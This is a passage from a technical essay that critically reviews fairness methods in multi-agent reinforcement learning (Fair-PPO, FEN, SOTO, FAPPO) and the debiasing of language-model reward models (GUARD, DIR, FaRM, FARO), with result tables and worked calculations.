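| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 5.3 | 19.7% | 18.4% | 61.9% |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 3.8 | 27.6% | 21.2% | 51.2% |

With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.5$, Fair-PPO reduced the gap by 3% and treated almost exactly as many patients as PPO. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 made the gap 2% larger than PPO's. The table has no error bars, and differences this small in opposite directions could easily be due to chance.

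The 22% reduction came with 37 fewer patients treated per day, leaving 231 of the 300 untreated. This looks like levelling down, although we can't tell from the published gap what happened to each group. The best clue is that impaired patients, who depend on escorts, waited longer for them: 4.07 minutes on average, up from 3.94 under PPO. The escort's travel time also rose, from 3.56 minutes to 3.77. These increases are small, but a policy meant to help impaired patients should reduce both times.

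FEN and SOTO had the largest gaps, so La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Fair-PPO found the fairest solutions. But an absolute gap is a poor way to compare hospitals that treat such different numbers of people, because a hospital that treated nobody might have no gap. Relative to the number of patients treated, SOTO had the smallest gap and the version of Fair-PPO judged fairest had the largest. This adjustment is rough because a patient's reward also depends on waiting and priority. But SOTO left only 60 patients untreated on an average day, so if at least 129 of the 300 patients were impaired, it treated more impaired patients than that version of Fair-PPO treated in total.

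Every method sent about half or more of its patients to the wrong ward. If each patient has one specialised ward, picking one of the six at random would find it about 17% of the time, but PPO and Fair-PPO found it only 4–6% of the time. They hadn't learned to match patients with their specialised wards, so their fairness gaps are weak evidence of how a fairness penalty would affect a policy that routes patients well.

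La Malfa and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to Fair-PPO relieving overcrowding by sending more patients to backup wards. The figures don't fit this explanation well. The version of Fair-PPO with the largest share of patients in backup wards had a larger gap than PPO, and the version with a 3% smaller gap used backup wards slightly less than PPO did. The researchers also associate smaller gaps with shorter waits for an escort. This holds when comparing PPO and Fair-PPO with FEN and SOTO, but among the three versions of Fair-PPO, the one with the smallest gap had the longest waits.

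### Ordinary PPO in two tables

La Malfa and colleagues measured conditional statistical parity by comparing impaired and unimpaired patients with the same medical priority. The criterion sums the three gaps, and the table below shows that sum.

| Method | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority | Total gap | Patients treated per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.32 | 5.30 | 8.10 | 18.72 | 63.85 |
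| Fair-PPO, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 5.19 | 5.39 | 7.44 | 18.02 | 64.15 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=1$ | 5.43 | 5.43 | 7.54 | 18.40 | 64.05 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ | 5.43 | 5.45 | 7.63 | 18.51 | 63.75 |
| FEN | 11.77 | 11.80 | 11.63 | 35.20 | 223.76 |
| SOTO | 9.17 | 9.14 | 9.11 | 27.42 | 239.95 |

All three versions of Fair-PPO narrowed the gap for low-priority patients and widened it for medium-priority ones. Two of the three also widened it for high-priority patients. The total gap fell by 1% to 4%. The largest reduction came with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the case where the published formula can't influence the policy. Either the code differs from the formula or a 4% difference is within normal variation between runs.

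The second explanation seems more likely. PPO has no fairness penalty, so changing the fairness criterion shouldn't affect it, yet it treated 105.92 patients a day in the first table and only 63.85 in the second. FEN and SOTO barely changed.

Every version of PPO and Fair-PPO in the two tables treated either about 106 patients or between 64 and 69. Training may produce one of two kinds of policy, largely by chance. If so, the 22% reduction in the gap could have occurred because the $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ run ended up in the low-throughput group, where ordinary PPO can also end up. Training each setting ten times from different random starting points would test this.

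La Malfa and colleagues warn that their findings should stimulate discussion rather than directly guide policy. The results don't justify using Fair-PPO in a hospital, but they are useful for designing the next experiment, which should report each group's rewards and the spread across repeated runs.

### FEN and the reward for being average

FEN shows that a method can narrow a gap and raise total reward at the same time, but its formula also rewards levelling down when the surplus can't go to anyone else. Let $u_i$ be an agent's average reward so far and $\bar u$ the average over all agents. Jiang and Lu give each agent the "fair-efficient" reward

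$$\hat r_i=\frac{\bar u/c}{\epsilon+|u_i/\bar u-1|},$$

where $c$ is the most an agent can earn in one step and $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.1 in their experiments. The top of the fraction rewards the agent when everyone does well. The bottom punishes it for being far from the average, above or below.

A single network trained on both aims would often get conflicting signals, so each agent has a controller that chooses between several sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy pursues the ordinary reward. The others learn behaviors that are easy to tell apart, such as moving to different corners. The controller tends to choose the first when its agent is behind and one of the others when its agent is ahead, which leaves resources for other agents. PPO trains the controller and all the sub-policies.

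In one of Jiang and Lu's games, ten characters chase ghosts. Eating a ghost makes a character larger and faster, which helps it catch more.

| Method | Ghosts eaten in total | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate selfish agents | 791 | 1 | 202 | 0.86 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 | 0.06 |
| FEN without the hierarchy | 251 | 23 | 26 | 0.06 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so zero means perfect equality. FEN made the agents almost equal. It also increased the total, because ten medium-sized characters caught more ghosts than a few giants. In a simpler game, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. FEN agents used the resource 90% of the time, compared with 96% for selfish agents, but the worst-off agent had it 18% of the time instead of never.

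The last row is a clear case of levelling down, which the coefficient of variation does not detect. Without the hierarchy, the agents were just as equal, but the best-off agent caught fewer ghosts than the worst-off agent did under full FEN.

The fair-efficient reward can even be higher for the worse outcome. Suppose $c=10$ and two agents have average rewards of 10 and 6. The mean is 8, each agent is 25% away from it, and each gets a fair-efficient reward of $0.8/0.35\approx2.3$. If the first agent throws away four units, both have 6, and each gets $0.6/0.1=6$. Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies waste nothing, but their proof assumes that agents can divide the resources between them in any proportion over time. In that case, the first agent could pass on two units, so both would have 8 and get a fair-efficient reward of 8. If it can't pass on its surplus, both agents get a higher fair-efficient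 reward when it throws the surplus away.

### Why a welfare function rejects levelling down

Economists have an older tool for this problem. A welfare function takes everyone's reward and returns one number for how good the outcome is overall. Zimmer and colleagues train agents to maximise a welfare function with three properties:

- **It respects Pareto dominance.** One outcome Pareto-dominates another if nobody is worse off and at least one person is better off. The dominating outcome must score higher.
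- **It favours equity.** Moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the difference between them.
- **It is impartial.** Swapping two people's rewards doesn't change the score.

The generalised Gini function has all three. It sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

$$W(u)=\sum_k w_k\,u^{\uparrow}_k,\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>0.$$

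Zimmer and colleagues use weights of $\frac12,\frac14,\frac18$ and so on. The outcome $(10,6)$ then scores $\frac12\times6+\frac14\times10=5.5$, and the levelled-down outcome $(6,6)$ scores $3+1.5=4.5$. The welfare function therefore ranks $(10,6)$ above $(6,6)$, whereas a measure of the gap would rank them the other way round. Because every weight is positive, taking reward from anyone without giving it to someone else always lowers the welfare score. Sharing the total of 16 from $(10,6)$ equally gives $(8,8)$, which scores highest at 6.

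For two people, this welfare function is equivalent to a gap penalty with a limited weight:

$$\tfrac12\min+\tfrac14\max=\tfrac34\Bigl(\text{mean}-\tfrac16\,\text{gap}\Bigr).$$

With two people, throwing away one unit of the better-off person's reward lowers the mean by half a unit and the gap by one unit. Levelling down therefore raises any objective that subtracts more than half the gap from the mean. Positive decreasing weights prevent this because they always keep the coefficient on the gap below one half. An explicit penalty could give the same protection if its coefficient were kept below one half too.

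With these weights, the function still accepts an outcome in which the better-off person loses up to two units for each unit the worse-off person gains. A designer who thinks this is too much can choose weights closer together. Another family of welfare functions adds up a concave function of each reward, such as its logarithm, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

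An impartial welfare function ignores which agent receives which reward, so it can miss inequality between groups. Suppose two fast agents earn 10 and 6, and two slow agents also earn 10 and 6. If the fast agents both earned 10 and the slow ones both earned 6, the welfare function would give the same score, although the gap between the groups' average rewards would rise from 0 to 4. Fair-PPO's measure detects this difference, which is the main argument for using protected attributes. Zimmer and colleagues allow a "user" to be a group of people, so a designer could instead apply the welfare function to the groups' average rewards. It would then favour the slow group whenever that group was behind, but its score would never rise because the fast group became poorer while no one benefited.

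### How SOTO and FAPPO train for welfare

The welfare function also gives PPO a usable gradient. Let $J_k$ be user $k$'s expected return. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta W(J)=\sum_k\frac{\partial W}{\partial J_k}\,\nabla_\theta J_k,$$

so PPO can use a weighted sum of the users' advantages in place of the ordinary advantage. Suppose an action has an advantage of $+1$ for the worse-off user and $-1.5$ for the better-off one. The weighted sum is $\frac12\times1-\frac14\times1.5=0.125$, and PPO makes the action more likely. An unweighted sum would be $-0.5$, and PPO would make it less likely. Fair-PPO's loss lacks this link between an action and its effect on each group.

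The calculation is harder with several independent agents, because each observes only its own part of the environment. In SOTO, agents share their estimated advantages during training. Each agent has a self-oriented policy network, which learns to earn reward for its own users, and a team-oriented one, which learns to raise welfare. The team-oriented network receives the self-oriented network's suggested actions and the neighbours' estimated returns as inputs. The agent begins training with the self-oriented network, switches to the team-oriented one more and more often, and uses only the team-oriented one after the halfway point. Zimmer and colleagues reason that an agent has to know how to earn reward before it can learn to share.

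Their comparisons support the two-network design. In the ghost-chasing game, SOTO gave a higher total, a higher minimum and a lower coefficient of variation than PPO maximising the same welfare function with one network. Trained on the generalised Gini function, it also beat FEN on efficiency and equity. On a simulated grid of nine traffic lights, where some junctions naturally get more traffic, SOTO had the lowest waiting times. FEN spread the waiting more evenly than a random policy but had the highest total waiting time, which Zimmer and colleagues attribute to its assumption that everyone has equal access to resources. SOTO also has weaknesses. Each agent's critic ignores how other agents' actions affect its users, and the proof of convergence guarantees only that training gets within some distance of the best welfare.

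FAPPO, from Siddique, Li and Cao's *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is designed to get similar results without special networks. It starts from independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations, and uses the generalised Gini function as the objective. A second version, AT-FAPPO, lets agents exchange information through an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each message.

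Siddique and colleagues tested FAPPO and AT-FAPPO in two games. In the first, three agents moved around a small grid, where their actions had random effects. FAPPO and AT-FAPPO had the highest total rewards and the lowest coefficients of variation, and only they significantly raised the worst-off agent's reward. FEN and SOTO did worse, which the researchers attribute to a design meant for settings where agents need information about their neighbours. In the ghost-chasing game, FAPPO and AT-FAPPO again had high total income, low variation and a high minimum. These results are the opposite of levelling down, but they come from bar charts in a short paper, and neither game has protected groups.

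The formulas also don't make clear why FAPPO should be fair. The method assumes that an agent's return depends only on its own policy, so the welfare weight only multiplies that agent's own gradient. A worse-off agent then takes larger learning steps, but nothing in the gradient trains a better-off agent to leave anything for it. For the same reason, Zimmer and colleagues drop the weight from SOTO's self-oriented network when an agent serves one user, noting that it only scales the learning rate. SOTO's team-oriented network avoids the problem by using other agents' advantages.

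Siddique and colleagues replace each agent's own reward with the team's reward as an approximation. This rewards agents for raising the total, regardless of who receives it. Their published clipped objective also contains no welfare weights. As with Fair-PPO, the reported improvement may depend on something in the code that is missing from the formulas. The selfish PPO agents in Jiang and Lu's version of the ghost-chasing game were very unequal, so it would help to know what Siddique and colleagues did differently to get such good results from independent learners.

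All of these methods assume that every agent follows the training objective. *Learning to Contest* (2026) shows how selfish agents can exploit a welfare-maximising team by free-riding. If a well-off agent leaves a resource for a worse-off one, a selfish agent can take it first. When each resource goes entirely to one agent, the others have no efficient way to be selfish in return. They do have an efficient response when agents can vary how strongly they compete for a resource, and the paper shows that a policy that conditions on others' past behaviour can learn to use it.

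## Adversarial heads on the reward models of language models

Fair-PPO's penalty barely affects the policy because it is part of the loss, whereas anything in the reward affects what PPO learns. A language model's reward comes mainly from a reward model, so several researchers have tried to remove biases from it before PPO starts. Adversarial and related methods have greatly reduced known biases towards flattery and formatting, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. There is much less evidence on social bias. *GUARD* (2025) addresses this bias by trying to make scores independent of the kind of harm a response could do, which may be the wrong aim.

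### How PPO amplifies a small bias

A biased classifier makes mistakes about the cases it receives. A biased reward model does more damage because PPO generates new responses and moves the policy towards whichever ones score highest. We can calculate how far this could go. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

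If the reward model adds a bonus $b$ to every response with some irrelevant feature, and the responses are otherwise equally good, the odds that the policy produces the feature rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. With a bonus of 0.2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer a response with the feature to an otherwise identical one 55% of the time. That bias looks small, but with a $\beta$ of 0.1, if half of the original model's responses had the feature, 88% of the trained model's would. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 98%. PPO may stop well short of the best policy, so the real effect could be smaller.

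Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained reward models on responses that varied in truthfulness and in how well they followed instructions. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the model was 69.3% accurate on pairs like those in the training data and 64.5% accurate on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on the first kind of pair but only 57.8% on the second. PPO can push a policy towards responses unlike those in the training data, and such correlations may no longer hold for these responses.

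These biases are common. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) lists other known problems, including social bias and category bias, in which scores vary significantly between categories of data. Huang, Qiu and colleagues warn that training a language model with a biased reward model can amplify undesirable behaviour.

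### Attaching the adversary

A reward model usually has two parts. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, and a small score head turns that list into the score $R(x,y)$. An adversarial head is a second small network that tries to predict a category $C$ from either the list or the score. With $y^w$ for the response people preferred and $y^l$ for the other one, the objective is

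$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;-\mathbb E\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R_\theta(x,y^w)-R_\theta(x,y^l)\bigr)\bigr]-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi).$$

The first term is the preference loss, which is small when preferred responses score higher. The second is the usual adversarial term.

Researchers often describe the aim as reducing mutual information, which measures how much the score reveals about the category:

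$$I(R;C)=H(C)-H(C\mid R).$$

In the loan example, a perfect forecast reduced the uncertainty about an applicant's colour from 1 bit to 0.875 bits, so the mutual information between the forecast and the colour was 0.125 bits. Training lowers this mutual information by raising the adversary's loss. If the adversary is weaker than the best possible one, the mutual information appears smaller than it is.

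### GUARD and its harm categories

GUARD appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop Reliable ML from Unreliable Data. Its abstract outlines the method and results but gives no formulas or figures. The method uses adversarial training to minimise the mutual information between reward scores and "sensitive categories", and the abstract refers to expert-defined categories of harm. The resulting reward model is called Fair-RM.

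PPO then trains a language model with Fair-RM and a curiosity bonus. In reinforcement learning, a curiosity bonus typically rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. GUARD uses one to keep responses diverse, since PPO can otherwise narrow them to a few that score well.

The abstract reports results on four datasets:

- On CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests of social stereotypes, Fair-RM's bias was close to neutral.
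- On HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, there was less disparity after PPO.
- On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the method scaled to 19 categories.

The abstract also reports better calibration and more stability when the data changed.

Neutrality on a stereotype test is weak evidence on its own, because a reward model that gave every sentence the same score would also be neutral but useless for training. We would need to know how often Fair-RM agrees with human preferences compared with the same model trained without an adversary. The curiosity bonus also makes the PPO result harder to interpret, because more varied responses might reduce the disparity even with an ordinary reward model. Training one policy with Fair-RM alone and another with the bonus alone would separate the two effects.

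*GUARD* also describes its reward models as "verifiably category-independent". This claim is more plausible for a score than for a text encoding, because a developer can directly compare the distribution of a single number across categories. But the result would hold only for the tested responses, and PPO is designed to find new ones. A companion paper, *Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, lists reward hacking as an open challenge, along with larger models and non-discrete categories.

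### An adversary that predicts what the labeller wanted

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a much fuller account of an adversarial reward model. They also used HH-RLHF, which has two parts. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, and the dataset labels the other as preferred. A reward model trained on this data may fail to separate the type of prompt from what the labeller wanted. It never learns, for instance, which response to a provocative prompt is more helpful.

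Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the data to which other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They varied the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the labeller's aim, from 50% (no connection) to 100% (the original data). All their reward models were small networks trained on fixed text encodings from Llama-3-8B.

The base model received the labeller's aim as an extra input. A second model computed a shared representation and passed it to either a helpfulness or a harmlessness score head. The third added an adversary trained to predict the labeller's aim from the shared representation, with gradient reversal and $\lambda=1$. The aim served as a stand-in for the prompt type, which the model didn't receive. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

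| Matching examples in training | Mismatched test pairs: base | Two heads | Two heads and adversary | Matched test pairs: two heads | Two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

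The adversary helped most when 80% or 90% of the examples matched, raising accuracy on mismatched pairs by 2.7 and 2.6 points respectively. It didn't reduce accuracy on matched pairs in any of these settings. When all the examples matched, it didn't help with mismatched pairs, because removing information about the prompt type doesn't supply the human preferences missing from the training data.

At 50%, the text carries no information about the labeller's aim, so the adversary should have nothing to remove, yet accuracy on mismatched pairs still rose by 0.8 points. The adversary may also have made it harder for the network to memorise its training examples. If so, part of the gain in the other rows comes from reduced memorisation, not from removing bias.

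This adversary predicts a labeller's aim, not a group of people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't train a policy with PPO. They assumed that developers know each labeller's aim, though developers usually don't, and concluded that collecting better data matters more than changing the architecture.

### Length, flattery and bold type

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did test their reward models with PPO. Their method, DIR, which they presented at ICLR 2026, keeps the preference loss and adds an estimate of how much the model's internal representation reveals about a bias label $b$. For length, the label records whether the preferred response is the longer of the two. A small head $q$ predicts this label from $\Delta h$, the difference between the two responses' representations. The estimate is

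$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\bigr].$$

The first term uses each pair's own label and the second uses labels from pairs picked at random. If the representations don't help the head predict the label, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. The head trains to predict the label well, while the reward model trains to reduce the estimate. (The published loss has a minus sign that would make training increase it. Since the bias fell in the experiments, this is probably a misprint.)

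When the head is accurate, the estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information, which is safer than the lower bound an ordinary adversary gives. But an inaccurate head can make the estimate too low. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the reward model changes so quickly that the head always gives the correct label a probability of only 1%. The estimate is then about $-2.3$, although mutual information can't be negative. The reward model can therefore still gain by fooling the current head, as the text encoders did.

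Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and response length fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR. That was the lowest correlation among the methods they compared, but most of the original correlation remained. Some of it may be legitimate, since longer responses can be better.

The effect on preference accuracy depended on the weight of the debiasing term.

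| Reward model | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.8% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 68.1% |
| DIR, $\lambda=1$ | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| DIR, $\lambda=10$ | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 70.2% |

With $\lambda=1$, DIR improved accuracy on hard pairs with almost no downside. With $\lambda=10$, accuracy rose by almost 22 points on hard pairs but fell by 14 points on easy ones, where simple cues such as length often point to the right answer. The overall figure does not show this trade-off. The heavier weight also caused a significant drop on another benchmark, RewardBench, so Li and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ in their main experiments.

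They then used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.8% before training, 63.3% after training with an ordinary reward model and 66.2% with DIR. About three quarters of DIR's gain over the starting model came from a single trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Across the other eight, the average gain was 0.9 points, and reading comprehension fell by 4.5 points. DIR thus caused no general loss of capability, though its gains were concentrated in one benchmark. Responses also became shorter, averaging 679 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 754 for the baseline.

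To test for sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training responses, more often to preferred ones than to rejected ones. When 80% of the training examples were affected, an ordinary reward model was 86.4% accurate on clean test pairs. Adding the phrase to the worse response in each pair cut its accuracy to 79.7%. With DIR, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%.

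In the formatting test, an ordinary reward model learned a strong bias from little bad data. Of the training pairs, 0.7% wrongly favoured bold text and 1.4% wrongly favoured lists, yet the model preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. With DIR, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on one of the four parts and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the others. Deleting the bad examples removed the bias just as well, but lowered accuracy on all four parts by 4 to 8 points. That is a surprisingly large drop for removing about 2% of the data. If it reflects variation between training runs, some of DIR's gains may too.

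Reducing two biases at once was harder. When the flattering phrase affected 40% of the examples, debiasing for sycophancy alone raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a second head for length lowered it to 84.4%. A developer who uses separate heads to remove many biases may therefore lose much of the benefit of each.

### When the kind of harm should affect the score

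A flattering phrase or bold type shouldn't affect the reward, so it makes sense to remove their influence. The same is true of many protected attributes. For example, a reward model shouldn't score a reference letter lower because it is about a woman. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses explicit constraints to address such demographic attributes. GUARD's categories are different because some kinds of harm are usually worse than others, so the category can reasonably affect the reward.

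Suppose every prompt in a dataset has two harmful responses. One insults a colleague, and the other explains how to sabotage the colleague's brakes. An ordinary reward model gives them average scores of $-2$ and $-8$. If the score must be independent of the category, the two averages must be equal. With $\beta=2$, training on the original scores would reduce the policy's odds of choosing sabotage over the insult by a factor of about 20. Equal scores would leave those odds unchanged. A good policy would give neither response, but PPO can only learn which bad responses are worst if the reward model ranks them.

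GUARD's effect also depends on whether "harmless" counts as a category. If it does, full independence would require harmless responses to score no better on average than harmful ones, which would defeat the purpose of safety training. If GUARD applies the penalty only among harmful responses, the reward model can still prefer harmless ones. It is unclear from the abstract which approach GUARD takes. Li and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier method that forces two score distributions to match. They warn that it can give very different responses nearly the same score.

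Independence is less of a concern when the category belongs to the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the preference loss depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 points to every response to a medical question therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The best policy doesn't change either, because the factor of $e^{3/\beta}$ applies to every response and cancels out. A developer could use such shifts to equalise average scores across types of prompt without losing information about severity, but the policy would be no fairer. If GUARD measured disparity on HH-RLHF by comparing average scores for helpful and harmless prompts, part of its improvement could come from such shifts.

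A better aim would be to make the score independent of the category only among responses that are equally severe:

$$I(R;C\mid S)=0,$$

where $S$ is a severity rating. The adversary would receive the severity rating along with the score, just as an adversary for equalised odds receives the true label. The reward model could then penalise sabotage more than an insult, but it couldn't treat fraud more leniently than harassment of the same severity. This would require ratings that are comparable across categories, so someone would have to decide how much fraud is as bad as a given amount of harassment.

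## Fairness constraints on the reward model: the FARO method

Developers who know which group each example belongs to can measure how differently the reward model treats the groups and limit that difference during training, instead of using an adversarial head to hide the category from the model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO), by Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (February 2026), does this with Lagrange multipliers. In their best result on stereotypes, choosing answers with a FARO reward model cut a small language model's bias score from 14.73 to 6.81 and barely changed its accuracy. They also claim to prove that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer policy, but the proof relies on a step that is false in general, and their experiments hardly test the claim.

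### Whose preferences reward models match

Reward models match the preferences of some groups of people more often than those of others. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people around the world talked to language models and rated the responses. For each group, they calculated how often the reward model ranked two responses the same way the person did. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

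| Attribute | Gap across the nine models | Models with a significant difference (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The gaps for religion look worst partly because there are many religions, some with few participants, and the distance between the highest and lowest of many noisy rates tends to be large. One model's 10.1-point gap for religion was not significant. The significance test also treats comparisons as independent, but each person made several, so it probably overstates the evidence. Even so, differences by ethnicity in all nine models are hard to explain by chance.

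Li, Fang and colleagues also asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and had a reward model score the answers. Non-religious answers averaged $-6.33$, Muslim ones $-7.08$ and Buddhist ones $-7.23$. For two answers whose scores differ by 0.9, the gap between the non-religious and Buddhist averages, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 71% of the time. This test is weaker than the first because language models wrote the answers, which may differ from what members of each group would write.

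They suspect that the people who label preference data come disproportionately from certain regions. Balancing the labellers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a single reward model has to average over people who disagree. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, found that averaging gave too little weight to minorities' preferences even in a controlled setting with noise-free data. Learning the different kinds of preference separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6.

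Li, Fang and colleagues tried a simpler repair, FaRM. They took pairs of answers written from different groups' perspectives and fine-tuned the reward model to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\bigl[(R_\theta(x,y^1)-R_\theta(x,y^2))^2\bigr]+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters. The first term pulls the two scores together and the second keeps the model close to what it was. The agreement gap, averaged over the nine attributes, fell from 5.9 points to 3.4 for a reward model based on Gemma-2B and from 5.5 to 3.1 for one based on LLaMA-3.2-3B.

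Average accuracy across the four parts of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell substantially, by 4.6 points for the first model and 8.6 for the second. FaRM's objective doesn't refer to people's actual preferences, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would satisfy the first term perfectly. The gap may have narrowed partly because the reward model agrees less with everybody, although Li, Fang and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups it had previously served badly.

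### A preference as a classification

FARO adds fairness constraints to the preference loss. Choi and colleagues treat ranking two responses as a yes-or-no decision. The reward model gives the response people preferred a probability of $p=\sigma\bigl(R(x,y^w)-R(x,y^l)\bigr)$, and it ranks the pair correctly if $p$ is above one half. Each pair also has a sensitive attribute $S$, which should not affect the result, and a permitted attribute $U$, which may. For example, an educational chatbot's advice may depend on a pupil's age but should not depend on their gender. The attributes can describe the user or people mentioned in the prompt.

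The three criteria have familiar names, but they work differently here from at the loan desk.

**Demographic parity** requires the average of $p$ to be the same for every group. In the loan example, this criterion ignored whether a decision was correct, but here $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the right answer, so equal averages mean equal agreement with each group's preferences. The difference between groups' averages is close to the gap that Li, Fang and colleagues measured.

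**Equalised odds** adds a condition on $Y$. In the November 2025 draft, $Y$ is the human preference. Since $y^w$ is by definition the preferred response, the condition changes nothing when each pair is listed with $y^w$ first. In the February version, $Y$ records whether the reward model ranked the pair correctly. The criterion then requires equal average confidence across groups, both among correct rankings and among mistakes, which differs from requiring equal error rates.

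**Counterfactual fairness** requires the average of $p$ to be equal across groups among examples with the same $U$. This is conditional statistical parity, and the earlier draft calls it "conditional fairness" in places. The definition involves no causal model and no comparison with what would have happened to the same person in another group.

Making a reward model agree equally often with two groups can require lowering its agreement with one of them. Suppose blue users prefer short answers and green users prefer long ones. When a pair contains one short and one long answer, a reward model that isn't given the user's group agrees with one group exactly when it disagrees with the other. On such pairs, it can agree equally often with both groups only by agreeing with each half the time. Choi and colleagues allow the reward model to take the group as an input, which avoids this conflict, but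 someone must then supply or guess the user's group whenever the model scores a response.

### Soft gaps and a reference group

In each round, FARO trains a reward model and then raises the multipliers on the constraints that the model violated, as Agarwal and colleagues' method does for classifiers.

Like a hard cut-off, a count of correct rankings doesn't let gradients through, so FARO replaces it with the average probability $q_i=\mathbb E[p\mid S=i]$. The gap in these averages is not an upper bound on the true gap, although Choi and colleagues state that it is.

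Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 60% on every blue pair. It gives 90% on six out of ten green pairs and 15% on the other four. Both averages are 60%, so the soft gap is zero. But the model ranks all the blue pairs correctly and only 60% of the green ones, so the true gap is 40 points.

The number of constraints is the other practical difficulty. Comparing every group with every other takes 45 comparisons for ten groups, and combinations such as "married Asian woman" quickly produce many more groups. FARO picks one reference group and compares the others only with it:

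$$|q_1-q_i|\le\gamma_i,\qquad i=2,\dots,p.$$

Ten groups now need nine comparisons, but the limit on differences between groups other than the reference group is looser. With a tolerance of 5 points and a reference group at 65%, one group can be at 60% and another at 70%. Both satisfy their constraints, but they differ by 10 points.

### Testing the guarantees

The first guarantee is a certificate for the reward model. With high probability, it says, the fairness gap will exceed the tolerance by no more than the sum of three terms. One comes from stopping each round of training early, one shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and one depends on the size of the smallest group, $n_{\min}$:

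$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 examples from the smallest group and 95% confidence, the square root alone is 0.17, or 17 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant that the paper doesn't specify. For small groups, the certificate therefore says little.

Its proof also doesn't cover neural networks. The algorithm starts each round from new random parameters, then returns the average of the parameters across rounds. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may produce a network that performs badly. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the fairness measure is convex in the parameters. Agarwal and colleagues, who faced the same difficulty, drew one of their trained classifiers at random for each prediction instead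 of averaging parameters. The November draft also allows the developer to keep the round that does best on validation data, which makes more sense in practice but isn't covered by the proof.

**The drift bound.** The second guarantee concerns the policy after PPO. It limits how much worse the fairness gap $\Delta$ can get as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the model it started from:

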